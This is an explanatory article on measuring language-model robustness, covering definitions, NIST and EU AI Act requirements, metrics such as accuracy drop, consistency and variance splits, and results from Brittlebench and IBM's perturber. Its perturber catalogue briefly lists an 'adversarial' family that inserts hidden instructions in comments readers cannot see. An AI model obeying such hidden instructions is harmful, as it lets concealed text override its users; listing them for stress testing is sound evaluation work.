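# Robustness of language models: automated stress tests and expert judgement

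## What robustness means and who can judge it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies and private users use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. A model is robust if it keeps performing well when users reword a question, mistype it, bring unfamiliar material or try to trick the model. Most published scores measure only how many questions a model gets right on a fixed and tidy list, which is not enough to decide whether to trust it. Further evidence comes from automated tests, which alter the questions by rule and count the errors, and from domain experts, who read the questions and answers themselves.

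One user asks a model, "A train leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" A second user types the same question in a hurry, "A trian leavs at 14:10 adn the jorney takes 95 minuts. Wehn does it arive?" A third puts the original question in the middle of a long message about the station café, a lost umbrella and the queue at the ticket office. The right answer is 15:45 in all three cases. A model can answer the first user correctly and the other two incorrectly, and it would still get full marks on a test that includes only the first wording.

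How likely this is depends on the disturbance. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typos from hitting neighbouring keys lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points in its thinking mode, where it works through a problem before answering. That was 1.6 times the drop with reasoning switched off, although the two modes did almost equally well on clean text. Filler text did little harm. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 also held up fairly well when the testers padded the prompt (the text a user gives the model), but it lost accuracy when they added context. These results apply only to the models tested, so later models need to be tested separately.

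### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. A variant is a changed version of an item whose correct answer should stay the same, as the mistyped train question is of the clean one. A perturbation is the rule that turns an item into a variant. *perturber* (2026) is a software service that applies perturbations on request. These include rewording with different vocabulary, rewriting in plainer language, and translation into a second language and back.

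"Should be the same" is the hard part of that definition. According to the notes on *perturber*, translating a text into another language and back changes it more when the other language is more distant. If the text changes enough, the correct answer changes too. The tester has then accidentally created a new test item, and the model is not wrong to change its answer.

An adversarial input is one that somebody chose in order to make the model fail. It may look no different from an ordinary variant. If a tester adds random typing errors to a thousand questions, the results estimate how well the model copes with careless typing on average. An attacker might instead try a thousand misspellings of one forbidden request and keep the one that gets through. That misspelling may be no more scrambled than the tester's questions, but it is the worst case the attacker could find.

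Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Its three forms are easier to distinguish with some notation, where *x* is the input, *y* is the correct answer and *P* is how often something occurs. An insurer's model that sorts incoming messages into urgent and routine will serve as the example.

| What changes | In notation | At the insurer |
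|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | *P(x)* changes, *P(y given x)* does not | Customers start dictating their messages by phone, so the text arrives without punctuation; what makes a message urgent is as before |
| The frequency of the answers (label shift) | *P(y)* changes, *P(x given y)* does not | After a storm half the messages are urgent instead of one in twenty, though an urgent message reads as it always did |
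| The relation between input and answer (concept shift) | *P(y given x)* changes | The insurer decides that small water leaks are no longer urgent, so yesterday's message now has a different correct label |

A perturbation can imitate the first form quite well. For example, a tester can strip the punctuation from old messages and run them again. To imitate label shift, the tester has to change the mix of items rather than their wording. Concept shift is a worse problem because the answer key is out of date, so an automated test that uses it will give the better model a lower score.

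### Accuracy, consistency, robustness, reliability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If a model answers 90 of 100 clean questions correctly, its accuracy on them is 90%.

Consistency means giving the same result on repeated runs or across variants, right or wrong. A model can be perfectly consistent and still useless, for example if it wrongly says in all ten runs that a train arrives at 16:05.

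A model is robust if it performs about as well when its inputs or conditions change. If a model gives 90 correct answers on clean text and 88 after a tester adds typing errors, it is robust to typing errors at that rate; if it gives only 60, it is not. A claim of robustness must always name the change, since the same model may do much worse when questions are reworded. It must also give the starting level, because a model that scores 40 on both clean and mistyped text has lost nothing but is still a poor model. For this reason, Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, treat accuracy as the property without which the others are meaningless.

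A model can also keep the same total score while its results on individual questions change. If it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in both the clean and mistyped versions, but fails ten entirely different questions the second time, its result has flipped on 20 questions. A user who depends on one of those questions will find the model inconsistent.

Reliability includes consistency and robustness, as well as whether failures are predictable and how much harm they do. If two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, but one flags the ten it cannot handle and passes them to a person while the other answers all ten wrongly and with confidence, their accuracy is identical, but only the first is suitable for unsupervised use with customers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, approach the subject as engineers who certify machinery would. For them,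 a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence, which is no longer valid once those conditions materially change. They count it as a success when a system abstains because its reasoning is incomplete. They also count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, which comparison with an answer key would not reveal. In their view, average benchmark accuracy measures only capability, so consistency, robustness, predictability and safety each need their own measures.

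Researchers define robustness differently. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to maintain performance, consistency and reliability across many kinds of prompt. They treat reliability as part of robustness, whereas Pan and colleagues treat robustness as part of reliability. Kumar and Mishra's working definition is broader still and includes factual correctness, safety and fairness. They rightly name the lack of a standard definition as an obstacle to comparing studies. Two papers can both report that a model is "robust" when one tested typing errors and the other tested whether the model could be persuaded to produce dangerous instructions. When comparing scores, what the testers changed and what they counted as failure matter more than the label.

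### What official bodies mean by it

In the United States the usual reference is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its definition of robustness from an international technical specification, which says a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". These include unanticipated uses, and in an unexpected setting the system should also minimise potential harm to people. Reliability means performing as required without failure for a given time under given conditions. NIST ties reliability to the expected conditions of use and robustness to a broader set. Deliberate attack falls mainly under "secure and resilient", though the chapter describes resilience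 and robustness as related.

In its framework, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The framework is being revised, so its wording may change.

European law goes further by imposing a duty. The EU AI Act singles out "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or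 performance, and lists adversarial examples among the threats. Suppliers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

The Act never defines robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read paragraph 4 of Article 15 as covering unintentional causes of failure and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both and "adversarial robustness" for the second, so a laboratory's robustness report may cover what the law treats as cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues also note that Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. A language model inside a recruitment tool comes with instructions, filters, a database and a human user, any of which can correct or spoil its answer. A good score for the model alone is useful evidence about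 the tool but does not establish that the tool complies.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and toys. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which would set out in detail what a supplier should test, were late. Legislators fixed the new dates without tying them to the publication of the standards, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so suppliers should not count on another extension.

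The postponement is also an example of concept shift. Before the amendment, the last of the Act's rules were due to apply by 2 August 2027. A model that learned the old timetable will now give the wrong date when asked the same question.

### Three jobs for experts, and what a machine does instead

The word "expert" covers three kinds of work in the testing of models. Some experts write tests, such as a pharmacist who composes a case in which the patient mentions in passing a kidney complaint that changes the safe dose. Others check tests written by other people or by software, such as a lawyer who reads fifty reworded contract questions and removes the one in which "shall" has become "may". Others rate answers, such as a doctor who scores whether a patient could safely act on a model's reply. A careless writer leaves a gap that nobody notices, a careless checker lets a faulty item affect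 the score of every model tested, and a careless rater misjudges the answers they read. NIST gives subject-matter experts a role in interpreting test findings and in matching tests to the conditions of deployment, which is closest to checking and rating.

An automated stress test is a repeatable procedure that generates difficult inputs and scores the answers by rule or by machine. The tester takes items with known answers, perturbs them, gives the model both versions, scores the replies against the answer key and reports the difference between the two scores. Once the procedure exists, testing another model takes little extra work. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) randomly changed the wording of questions for seven models and found that accuracy fell in all of them. The drops ranged from 6.87% for GPT-5-nano to 35.68% for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, though the drop for LLaMA-3.2-1B was not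 statistically significant.

No panel of experts could match that coverage. Suppose a test has 500 items, with ten variants of each item and five runs per variant. That produces 25,000 answers for one model. At five minutes per answer, an expert would need about 2,080 hours to read them, which is roughly a working year.

The procedure cannot detect anything outside its rules. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a study of how models handle legal questions from people without a lawyer, added typing errors to a multiple-choice law question by deleting letters, swapping them or replacing them with ones from neighbouring keys. In one example, the instruction to select the statements that do "not" apply became "do nt apply". A human reader still understands this, but a slightly different error could have made the instruction ambiguous. The rule that removed the "o" treats the letters of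 "not" like any others, although the answer depends on that word. A lawyer checking the variants would look there first. The scoring is limited in the same way. If the model picks the right option but supports it with a court case that does not exist, a script that compares only answer letters marks the response as correct.

Experts notice such things only in the cases they have time to read. If a doctor examines a random sample of 50 answers and finds none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be close to 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a service that handles ten thousand patients a month, that could mean almost 600 dangerous answers. An automated test could narrow the range a great deal, but only if somebody had first managed to write a rule for what makes an answer dangerous.

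## Choosing what to measure

An automated test produces a table of right and wrong answers, which the tester has to turn into a score. In the table below, a model answers four items, each worded four ways. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Item | Wording 1 (original) | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Accuracy on the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
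| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Accuracy on the wording | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56% overall |

A tester could truthfully report a score of 75% on the original wording, 56% across all sixteen answers, or 25% when counting only items the model gets right in every wording. In the formulas below, Yᵢⱼ is the entry for item *i* under wording *j*, and *N* is the number of items.

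### Drop and range

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy:

drop = A₀ − A₁

A₀ is the accuracy on the original wording and A₁ the accuracy on a changed one. Here the drop is 75 − 50 = 25 percentage points. With several changed wordings, a tester can subtract either their average accuracy or the lowest one from A₀. *Brittlebench* uses the worst wording in each group of similar perturbations. Both methods give 25 points in the example because the three changed wordings have the same accuracy. If wording 4 had scored 75%, the average drop would be about 17 points and the worst drop still 25, so readers need to know which one a published figure reports in order to interpret it.

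Some researchers divide by the starting level instead of subtracting from it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Their score for robustness to rewording is

min(A₁ / A₀, 1)

which is the share of the original accuracy that survives, with a cap at 1. The example scores 0.67. A ratio treats the same loss more severely in a weak model: ten points off a starting level of 90% leaves 0.89, while ten points off 20% leaves 0.50. Because of the cap, a model that does better on the reworded questions gets the same perfect score as one that does not change at all. That is reasonable if only losses matter, but it hides the fact that the wording made a difference.

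The range is the accuracy on the best wording minus the accuracy on the worst, again 25 points here. It exceeds the drop whenever a changed wording raises accuracy. *Brittlebench* padded questions with extra characters, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points with quotation marks and gained 1.5 with spaces, so the range was about 3.3 points. Adding a wording can widen the range but never narrow it, so a range over fifty wordings will usually be larger than one over five for the same model. The number of wordings therefore has to appear next to the range.

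Drop and range both compare the averages at the bottom of the table. If one item goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, neither measure changes.

### Requiring every wording to succeed

A stricter measure counts an item only if the model answers it correctly in every wording:

all-wordings accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ ∏ⱼ Yᵢⱼ

The product for an item is 1 if all its entries are 1, and 0 otherwise. Only item A has a product of 1, so the score is 25%. If one correct wording were enough, A, B and C would all count, and the score would be 75%. The 50-point difference comes from items B and C, which the model answers correctly for some wordings but not others.

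This measure suits a service whose users phrase requests however they like and should always get the right answer. It ignores near misses, so item B, with three right answers out of four, fails just as item D does with none. Adding wordings can lower the score but never raise it. The measure is also very sensitive to faulty variants. Suppose an expert finds that wording 3 of item B has lost a "not", which changes the correct answer. Removing that cell raises the score from 25% to 50%, but overall accuracy only from 56% to 60%. A tester using this measure should plan for somebody to check the variants first.

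### Agreement without an answer key

A tester can also ask whether the model gives the same answer each time, right or wrong. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, call this output consistency:

output consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the model's outputs for item *i* are equivalent under all wordings and 0 if any two differ. This requires the answers themselves, because the ones and zeros are not enough. Say item D is a multiple-choice question whose right answer is B. If the model picks C all four times, items A and D both count as consistent and the score is 50%. If it picks C, A, D and C, only item A counts and the score is 25%. The model is equally wrong in both cases.

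Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) argue in *POSIX* that measures based on accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one mistake from a model that makes a new mistake each time. A repeated mistake is easier to find and correct, but a user who asks twice to make sure may take it for a well-founded answer. Measuring output consistency requires no answer key, so a company can do it on real, unlabelled customer messages, but a high score is not evidence that the answers are accurate.

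Strict agreement is also harder to achieve across many wordings. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used 24 configurations of each question, including paraphrases, different worked examples and random added text. For comparison, they calculated how often a model's results would agree across all the configurations if each one succeeded independently at the model's average accuracy. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 0.96²⁴, or about 38%, of items, and at 80% accuracy on less than 1%. A consistency score of 60% could therefore be quite good or rather poor, depending on the model's accuracy and the number of configurations.

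Softer versions give partial credit. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes two from earlier work: the share of pairs of answers that agree, and the share of answers in the largest group that agrees. Item B scores 50% and 75% on these, but zero on strict agreement. In their own experiments, Hejabi and colleagues report agreement, average performance and the spread of performance across wordings together. This was useful because an older training method, included for comparison, raised average performance by 1.4 points but lowered agreement by 0.4.

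Even identical answers can hide some sensitivity to wording. The index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose takes the answer the model gave to one wording and calculates how probable that same answer is under another. Each pair of wordings contributes

(1/L) × | log( P(y given x′) / P(y given x) ) |

where *y* is the answer, *x* the wording that produced it, *x′* the other wording and *L* the length of the answer in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If the probability of the one-token answer "B" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the pair contributes 0.41, although the model may still answer "B" both times. Averaging over all pairs and all items gives the index. It can reveal that an answer is close to flipping before it does. A tester who receives only text from a commercial service cannot calculate it, however, because it needs the model's probabilities.

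### Splitting the variance

The measures so far do not say why the entries in the table vary. Some items are harder than others, and some wordings trip the model up. *Brittlebench* separates these two sources with a standard result from statistics, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

For a table of ones and zeros this takes little arithmetic. The four items have accuracies of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5625. The squared distances from that mean average 0.137, which is the item part. Within an item of accuracy *p*, the variance is p(1 − p): 0 for A, 0.1875 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D. These average 0.109, which is the wording part. The two parts add up to 0.246, and the brittleness score is the wording part as a share of the total:

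brittleness = 0.109 / 0.246 = 0.44

So 44% of the variation in correctness comes from wording and 56% from the difficulty of the items.

The wording part can be divided again. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the general effect of wording from the interaction between item and wording. In the example, the general effect (wording 1 is easier than the others for the items as a whole) accounts for only 0.012 of the 0.109. The other 0.098, allowing for rounding, arises because different items fail under different wordings. Drop and range capture only the general effect. A developer who wanted to replace wording 1 with the "best" wording for each question would need to know the interaction, and no single template would fix the failures it causes.

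*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures nearly the same quantity by averaging the difference in correctness over every pair of wordings of an item. Items A and D score 0, B scores 0.50 and C scores 0.67, for an average of 0.29. With right-or-wrong scoring and *J* wordings, this average is always the wording part of the variance multiplied by 2J/(J − 1), so the two measures differ only in scale. The pairwise version is easier to explain, because 0.29 is the chance that, for two randomly chosen wordings of a random item, one succeeds and the other fails.

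Because the brittleness score is a share of the total variance, it can be high even when wording rarely affects a model's answers. The pairwise score does not have this weakness. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 items correctly in every wording and the last item correctly in two wordings out of four. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but its brittleness score is 0.50, worse than the 0.44 of the model in the example, because half of its very small variance comes from wording. A model that always fails the same half of the items has a brittleness score of zero. If every entry in the table is the same, the score is undefined because the total variance is zero. *Brittlebench* reduces the problem by adding up the variances over several benchmarks before dividing, so that a nearly solved benchmark carries little weight. Anyone who quotes the share should still report the accuracy and the wording variance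 with it.

The split also assumes that the wordings all test the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error* requires variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method constant. This condition is easy to miss. One of the four prompt styles in *ProSA* adds requirements about the output, which arguably changes the format as well as the wording. If one prompt asks for a single letter and another invites an explanation, part of the apparent effect of wording comes from letting the model reason.

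### Changes that cancel out

A tester who has one normal condition and one kind of disturbance can measure the change on each item directly. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, do this for irrelevant text placed before a question. For each item they calculate

Δᵢ = accuracy on item *i* with the disturbance − accuracy on item *i* without it

where each accuracy comes from repeated runs. They then define two measures. Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

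instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-hit items, for example the worst tenth. To calculate it, the tester sorts the items from greatest loss to greatest gain, averages the changes in the first tenth and reverses the sign.

Suppose that, in a test of 100 items, a disturbance turns 8 items from always right to always wrong, turns 8 from always wrong to always right, and leaves the other 84 unchanged. Average accuracy stays the same. Instability is 16%, because 16 items changed completely. Worst-tail degradation is 80 points, because the worst tenth consists of the 8 items that fell by 100 points and 2 that did not change.

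With the original wording as the normal condition, the changes for the four items in the table are 0 for A, −33 points for B, −67 points for C and 0 for D. Instability is 25%, the same as the drop, because no item improved. The two measures differ only when some items gain and others lose, so reporting both shows how much the gains and losses cancel out. The worst quarter, which is item C alone, loses 67 points.

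Instability can also miss effects that cancel out, because Zhang and colleagues average over all the disturbing texts before they take the absolute value. Suppose a model normally succeeds on an item half the time, but one text always makes it fail and another always makes it succeed. Then Δᵢ is zero and the item looks stable. The variance split would detect this. Both measures can also look good when a model's accuracy is low to begin with. Zhang and colleagues warn of this for GPT-4.1 on a very hard benchmark, where its accuracy was 3.8% before they added anything. Even if the model lost every right answer, and all of them lay in the worst tenth, the degradation would be at most 38 points.

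### Repeating the same question

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If *p* is the chance that a run succeeds on a given task, Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

averaged over tasks. The score is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. At p = 0.9 it is 0.64. The formula comes from the variance of a single run, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25: dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². It deliberately ignores accuracy, so p = 0.1 also scores 0.64.

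The score is too high when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times. Five runs cannot split evenly, so even a coin toss never scores 0, and it averages 0.20. The bias shrinks as runs are added, and it has little effect on comparisons if every model has the same number of runs.

For somebody who has to rely on the model, the chance that several runs all succeed is often more informative. If the runs are independent, it is

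pᵏ

for *k* runs, which researchers write as pass^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 8 it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A clerk who gives such a model the same kind of request eight times a day will see at least one failure on more than half of all days. To get all eight right on 95% of days, the success rate per run would have to be about 99.4%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which for the same model is almost 100%. It is the right measure when something can check the attempts and keep the good one, as when a programmer has a full set of tests for a piece of code. Otherwise it flatters the model.

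The 43% figure applies to a single task with p = 0.9, not to an average accuracy of 90% over many tasks. A model that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 90%, but its chance of solving a randomly chosen task eight times out of eight is 90%. The tester therefore has to calculate pᵏ for each task and then average the results, because raising the average accuracy to the power *k* usually gives too low a figure.

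### Separating chance from wording

Run-to-run variation also distorts the measures of wording. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering item C correctly, whatever the wording. If the tester runs each of the four wordings once, the results will include both right and wrong answers seven times out of eight. A row such as 1010 then looks like sensitivity to wording, and the variance split wrongly counts the row's whole variance of 0.25 as an effect of wording.

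Running each wording several times separates the variance due to wording from the variance due to chance. Suppose the tester runs each wording of item C ten times and gets 8, 2, 8 and 2 right answers. The variance due to wording is the variance of the success rates, 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.09. The variance due to chance is the variance within each wording, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. They again add up to 0.25, but now wording accounts for only 36% of it. With ten runs, the success rates themselves still vary a little by chance. If the counts had been 5, 5, 5 and 5, wording would account for none of the variance.

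*Brittlebench* derives this three-part split of item, wording and run, but its experiments use a single run per wording, so it describes its wording component as an upper bound. It treats the run-to-run part as negligible when the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, is zero or close to it. This approximation is reasonable for a model on the tester's own computers but weaker for commercial services, where Rabanser and colleagues point out that hardware rounding and server load can change an answer even at temperature zero.

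Chance distorts instability more than the other measures because instability uses absolute values, so random changes in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a test has 100 items with p = 0.9 each. If the tester runs it twice unchanged, each item has a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% chance of giving different results. Single runs would therefore show an instability of about 18% with no disturbance, more than the 16% in the example above. That example is alarming only because its items were *always* right and then *always* wrong, which the tester can know only by repeating the runs.

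The remedy is to estimate how much instability chance alone would produce, which is called the noise floor, and subtract it. Zhang and colleagues collect 20 answers to each question without irrelevant text, and 20 with it, two for each of ten texts. The noise floor comes from the first set alone:

1. For each question, draw results at random, with replacement, from the 20 undisturbed answers. Label some of the draws "without text" and the others "with text", in the same group sizes as in the real experiment.
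2. Calculate instability and worst-tail degradation from these draws. Any change is due to chance, because every draw comes from the undisturbed condition.
3. Repeat this many times and average the results. That average is the noise floor.
4. Subtract it from the figure observed in the real experiment.

Zhang and colleagues call the result a correction and don't claim it is an unbiased estimate. It probably removes too much when real changes are large, because chance adds almost nothing to the average size of the change on an item that truly collapses, yet the procedure still subtracts the floor. Worst-tail degradation has an additional problem, because some items land in the worst tenth through bad luck. The researchers therefore also run a check that uses one part of the answers to pick the worst-hit items and a separate part to measure their loss. An item that was only unlucky in the first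 part will tend to recover in the second.

Asking each of 500 questions 40 times takes 20,000 answers for one model on one benchmark, and it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this noise from the noise in a model's varying answers, which averaging over runs does reduce. Comparing two models question by question reduces the noise from the choice of questions, because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, but the tester still has to average over runs to reduce the noise from varying answers. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, with accuracy around 50%, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points before a conventional comparison of their totals is statistically significant. When Wang compares them problem by problem and averages over repeated runs, a difference of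 2 to 4 points is enough.

The same arithmetic applies to one model in two conditions. Suppose that adding typing errors to 100 questions changes 12 of a model's answers from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The score drops by 8 points. The standard error, calculated question by question, is 3.9 points, giving a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to almost 16. This suggests that typing errors lower the model's score, but measuring the size of the drop with useful precision would take far more than 100 questions.

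### From the cost of failure to a pass mark

The choice among these measures depends on what happens when the model is wrong. If a model makes twenty errors in a thousand cases and each costs €5, the total is €100. A single €10,000 error would cost a hundred times as much. An average works well when every error is small, but it is dangerous when a rare error can be this expensive. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a good average.

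It also matters whether a person sees the answer before it takes effect. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The assistant's user can reject a bad draft, but only if they read it carefully enough to notice the errors.

| What a failure looks like | Measure to put first | What to report with it |
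|---|---|---|
| Many small errors whose costs add up | Average drop in accuracy | Starting accuracy and the range |
| Two people with the same case get different answers | Output consistency | Accuracy, since consistent answers can be wrong |
| A user's phrasing decides whether an essential request works | All-wordings accuracy | Number of wordings, and who checked them |
| An unattended process fails if any one run fails | Chance that all *k* runs succeed | Success rate per task |
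| A few items fail badly while the average holds | Worst-tail degradation | Noise floor and starting accuracy |
| Somebody is trying to cause the failure | Attack success rate | Number of attempts allowed |
| The developer wants to know what to repair | Split of variance into item, wording and run | Total variance |

Published thresholds are a poor substitute for this reasoning. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as highly robust if its pairwise score is below 0.1, though they add that requirements differ from task to task. They tested twelve prompts per question, so a model could answer 18% of the questions correctly under six prompts and incorrectly under the other six, and still score just under 0.1. That much inconsistency may be acceptable for suggesting film titles, but it is not acceptable for checking drug interactions.

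The tester should settle the measure and the pass mark before running the test. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, as aviation does with certification. Such a minimum has little force if somebody chooses it after seeing the results. With a pass mark of 70%, the model in the four-item example passes on accuracy with the original wording and fails on every other measure of accuracy. A supplier can honestly report the first figure, and a competitor can honestly report 25%. Because both figures are accurate, this selective reporting is hard to detect from outside.

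Along with the pass mark, the tester should write down the set of wordings or the rule that generates them, the number of runs, the grounds for discarding a faulty variant, and how uncertainty will be treated. The treatment of uncertainty often decides the result. If the rule is "a drop of no more than 3 points", a measured drop of 2 points with a margin of error of 8 points doesn't show whether the model passed. It is safer to require that even the unfavourable end of the confidence interval meet the pass mark. The tester then has to work out the size of the test in advance. If about 16% of items change their result, as in the earlier example, a margin of 3 points either way takes roughly 680 items. If the first results show that the pass mark made no sense, the tester can still change it, but must apply the new mark to a fresh set of items.

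## Testing with rewordings, typing errors and irrelevant text

Once the measure and the pass mark are written down, the tester can build the test. For the insurer whose model sorts messages into urgent and routine, a sensible procedure has five steps.

1. Read a few hundred recent messages and note what customers do to their text: how many words they mistype, whether they dictate, what they paste in above the question. Choose perturbations that reproduce those habits at roughly the same rate.
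2. Take old messages with known labels and apply one perturbation at a time, leaving numbers, formulas and words such as "not" alone.
3. Give the model the originals and the variants several times each, under identical settings.
4. Compare every variant with its own original, and subtract the noise floor.
5. Combine the perturbations that did the most damage and run the test again, because a hurried customer may mistype words and paste in an old email in the same message.

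The typo rate in the first step can determine the result. With its default settings, the typo generator in *Brittlebench* alters about every second word, and few customers make that many typos. The accuracy of two freely downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, fell fairly steadily as the testers added more typos. An insurer whose customers mistype one word in twenty should therefore test at that rate and not rely on the published drop in accuracy.

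### A shared catalogue of changes

"Typos" can mean hitting a neighbouring key, leaving out a letter or swapping letters, and they can affect one word per question or half the words. Researchers often write their own software to add them, so two studies that report the effect of typos may have tested different things. IBM's *perturber* is meant to give researchers a shared definition of each change. Its catalogue has 68 perturbations in 11 families.

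| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | The text comes back as it was, for comparison |
| Words | Spelling, spacing and small words | "don't" becomes "dont" |
| Characters | Individual letters | "hello" becomes "hll" |
| Formatting | Layout | Line breaks in mid-sentence, as in a pasted email |
| Normalisation | Equivalent ways of writing the same thing | "e.g." becomes "for example" |
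| Padding | The start and end of the text | Extra quotation marks, spaces or blank lines |
| Context | A sentence in front of the text | An expression of urgency |
| Paraphrasing | Wording and sentence structure | Translation into another language and back |
| Reasoning | The way the task is set out | The premises in a different order |
| Schema | The formal description of the output that a program expects | The same fields in a different order |
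| Adversarial | Hidden additions | An instruction in a comment that readers cannot see |

Each entry has a name and parameters with default values. Random entries also take a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. For entries that don't call a language model, two laboratories using the same entry, parameters and seed get identical text. If they apply several perturbations, they must also use the same order. Capitalising each word and then deleting the space turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld". Testers can also call ten of the perturbations from *Brittlebench* through the same service.

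Laboratories that use the same names for perturbations may still test different texts, because sixteen of the perturbations call a language model, which may write a different paraphrase each time. To compare results, they have to exchange the finished texts. Eight entries are marked for exclusion from robustness tests because they add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. The evidence that the other entries preserve meaning comes from only six short inputs, so testers need to check this again on their own items.

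### Eight models and fifteen changes

*Brittlebench* applied fifteen perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open models, whose sizes are given in billions of parameters (the values a model learns in training). The table gives each model's accuracy on clean text and the points it lost to the most damaging perturbation of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

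| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Typing and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
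| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Every model lost at least 6.5 points to the type of typing or spacing error that harmed it most. Larger size helped only a little, since Qwen3 32B lost 7.5 points and the 4B version lost 9.3. The most harmful type of error varied between models. Typos harmed GPT-5 most, while Claude lost 4.3 points to typos and 6.5 to random runs of up to ten extra spaces, so testing Claude with typos alone would have missed its largest loss. Spaces around punctuation marks lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points.

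The models differed more when the prompt was padded with irrelevant characters. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points and GPT-5's by less than one. When the prompt included worked examples, the same quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points. A customer is unlikely to type five quotation marks, but a carelessly written program that wraps customers' messages before sending them to a model might well add stray characters.

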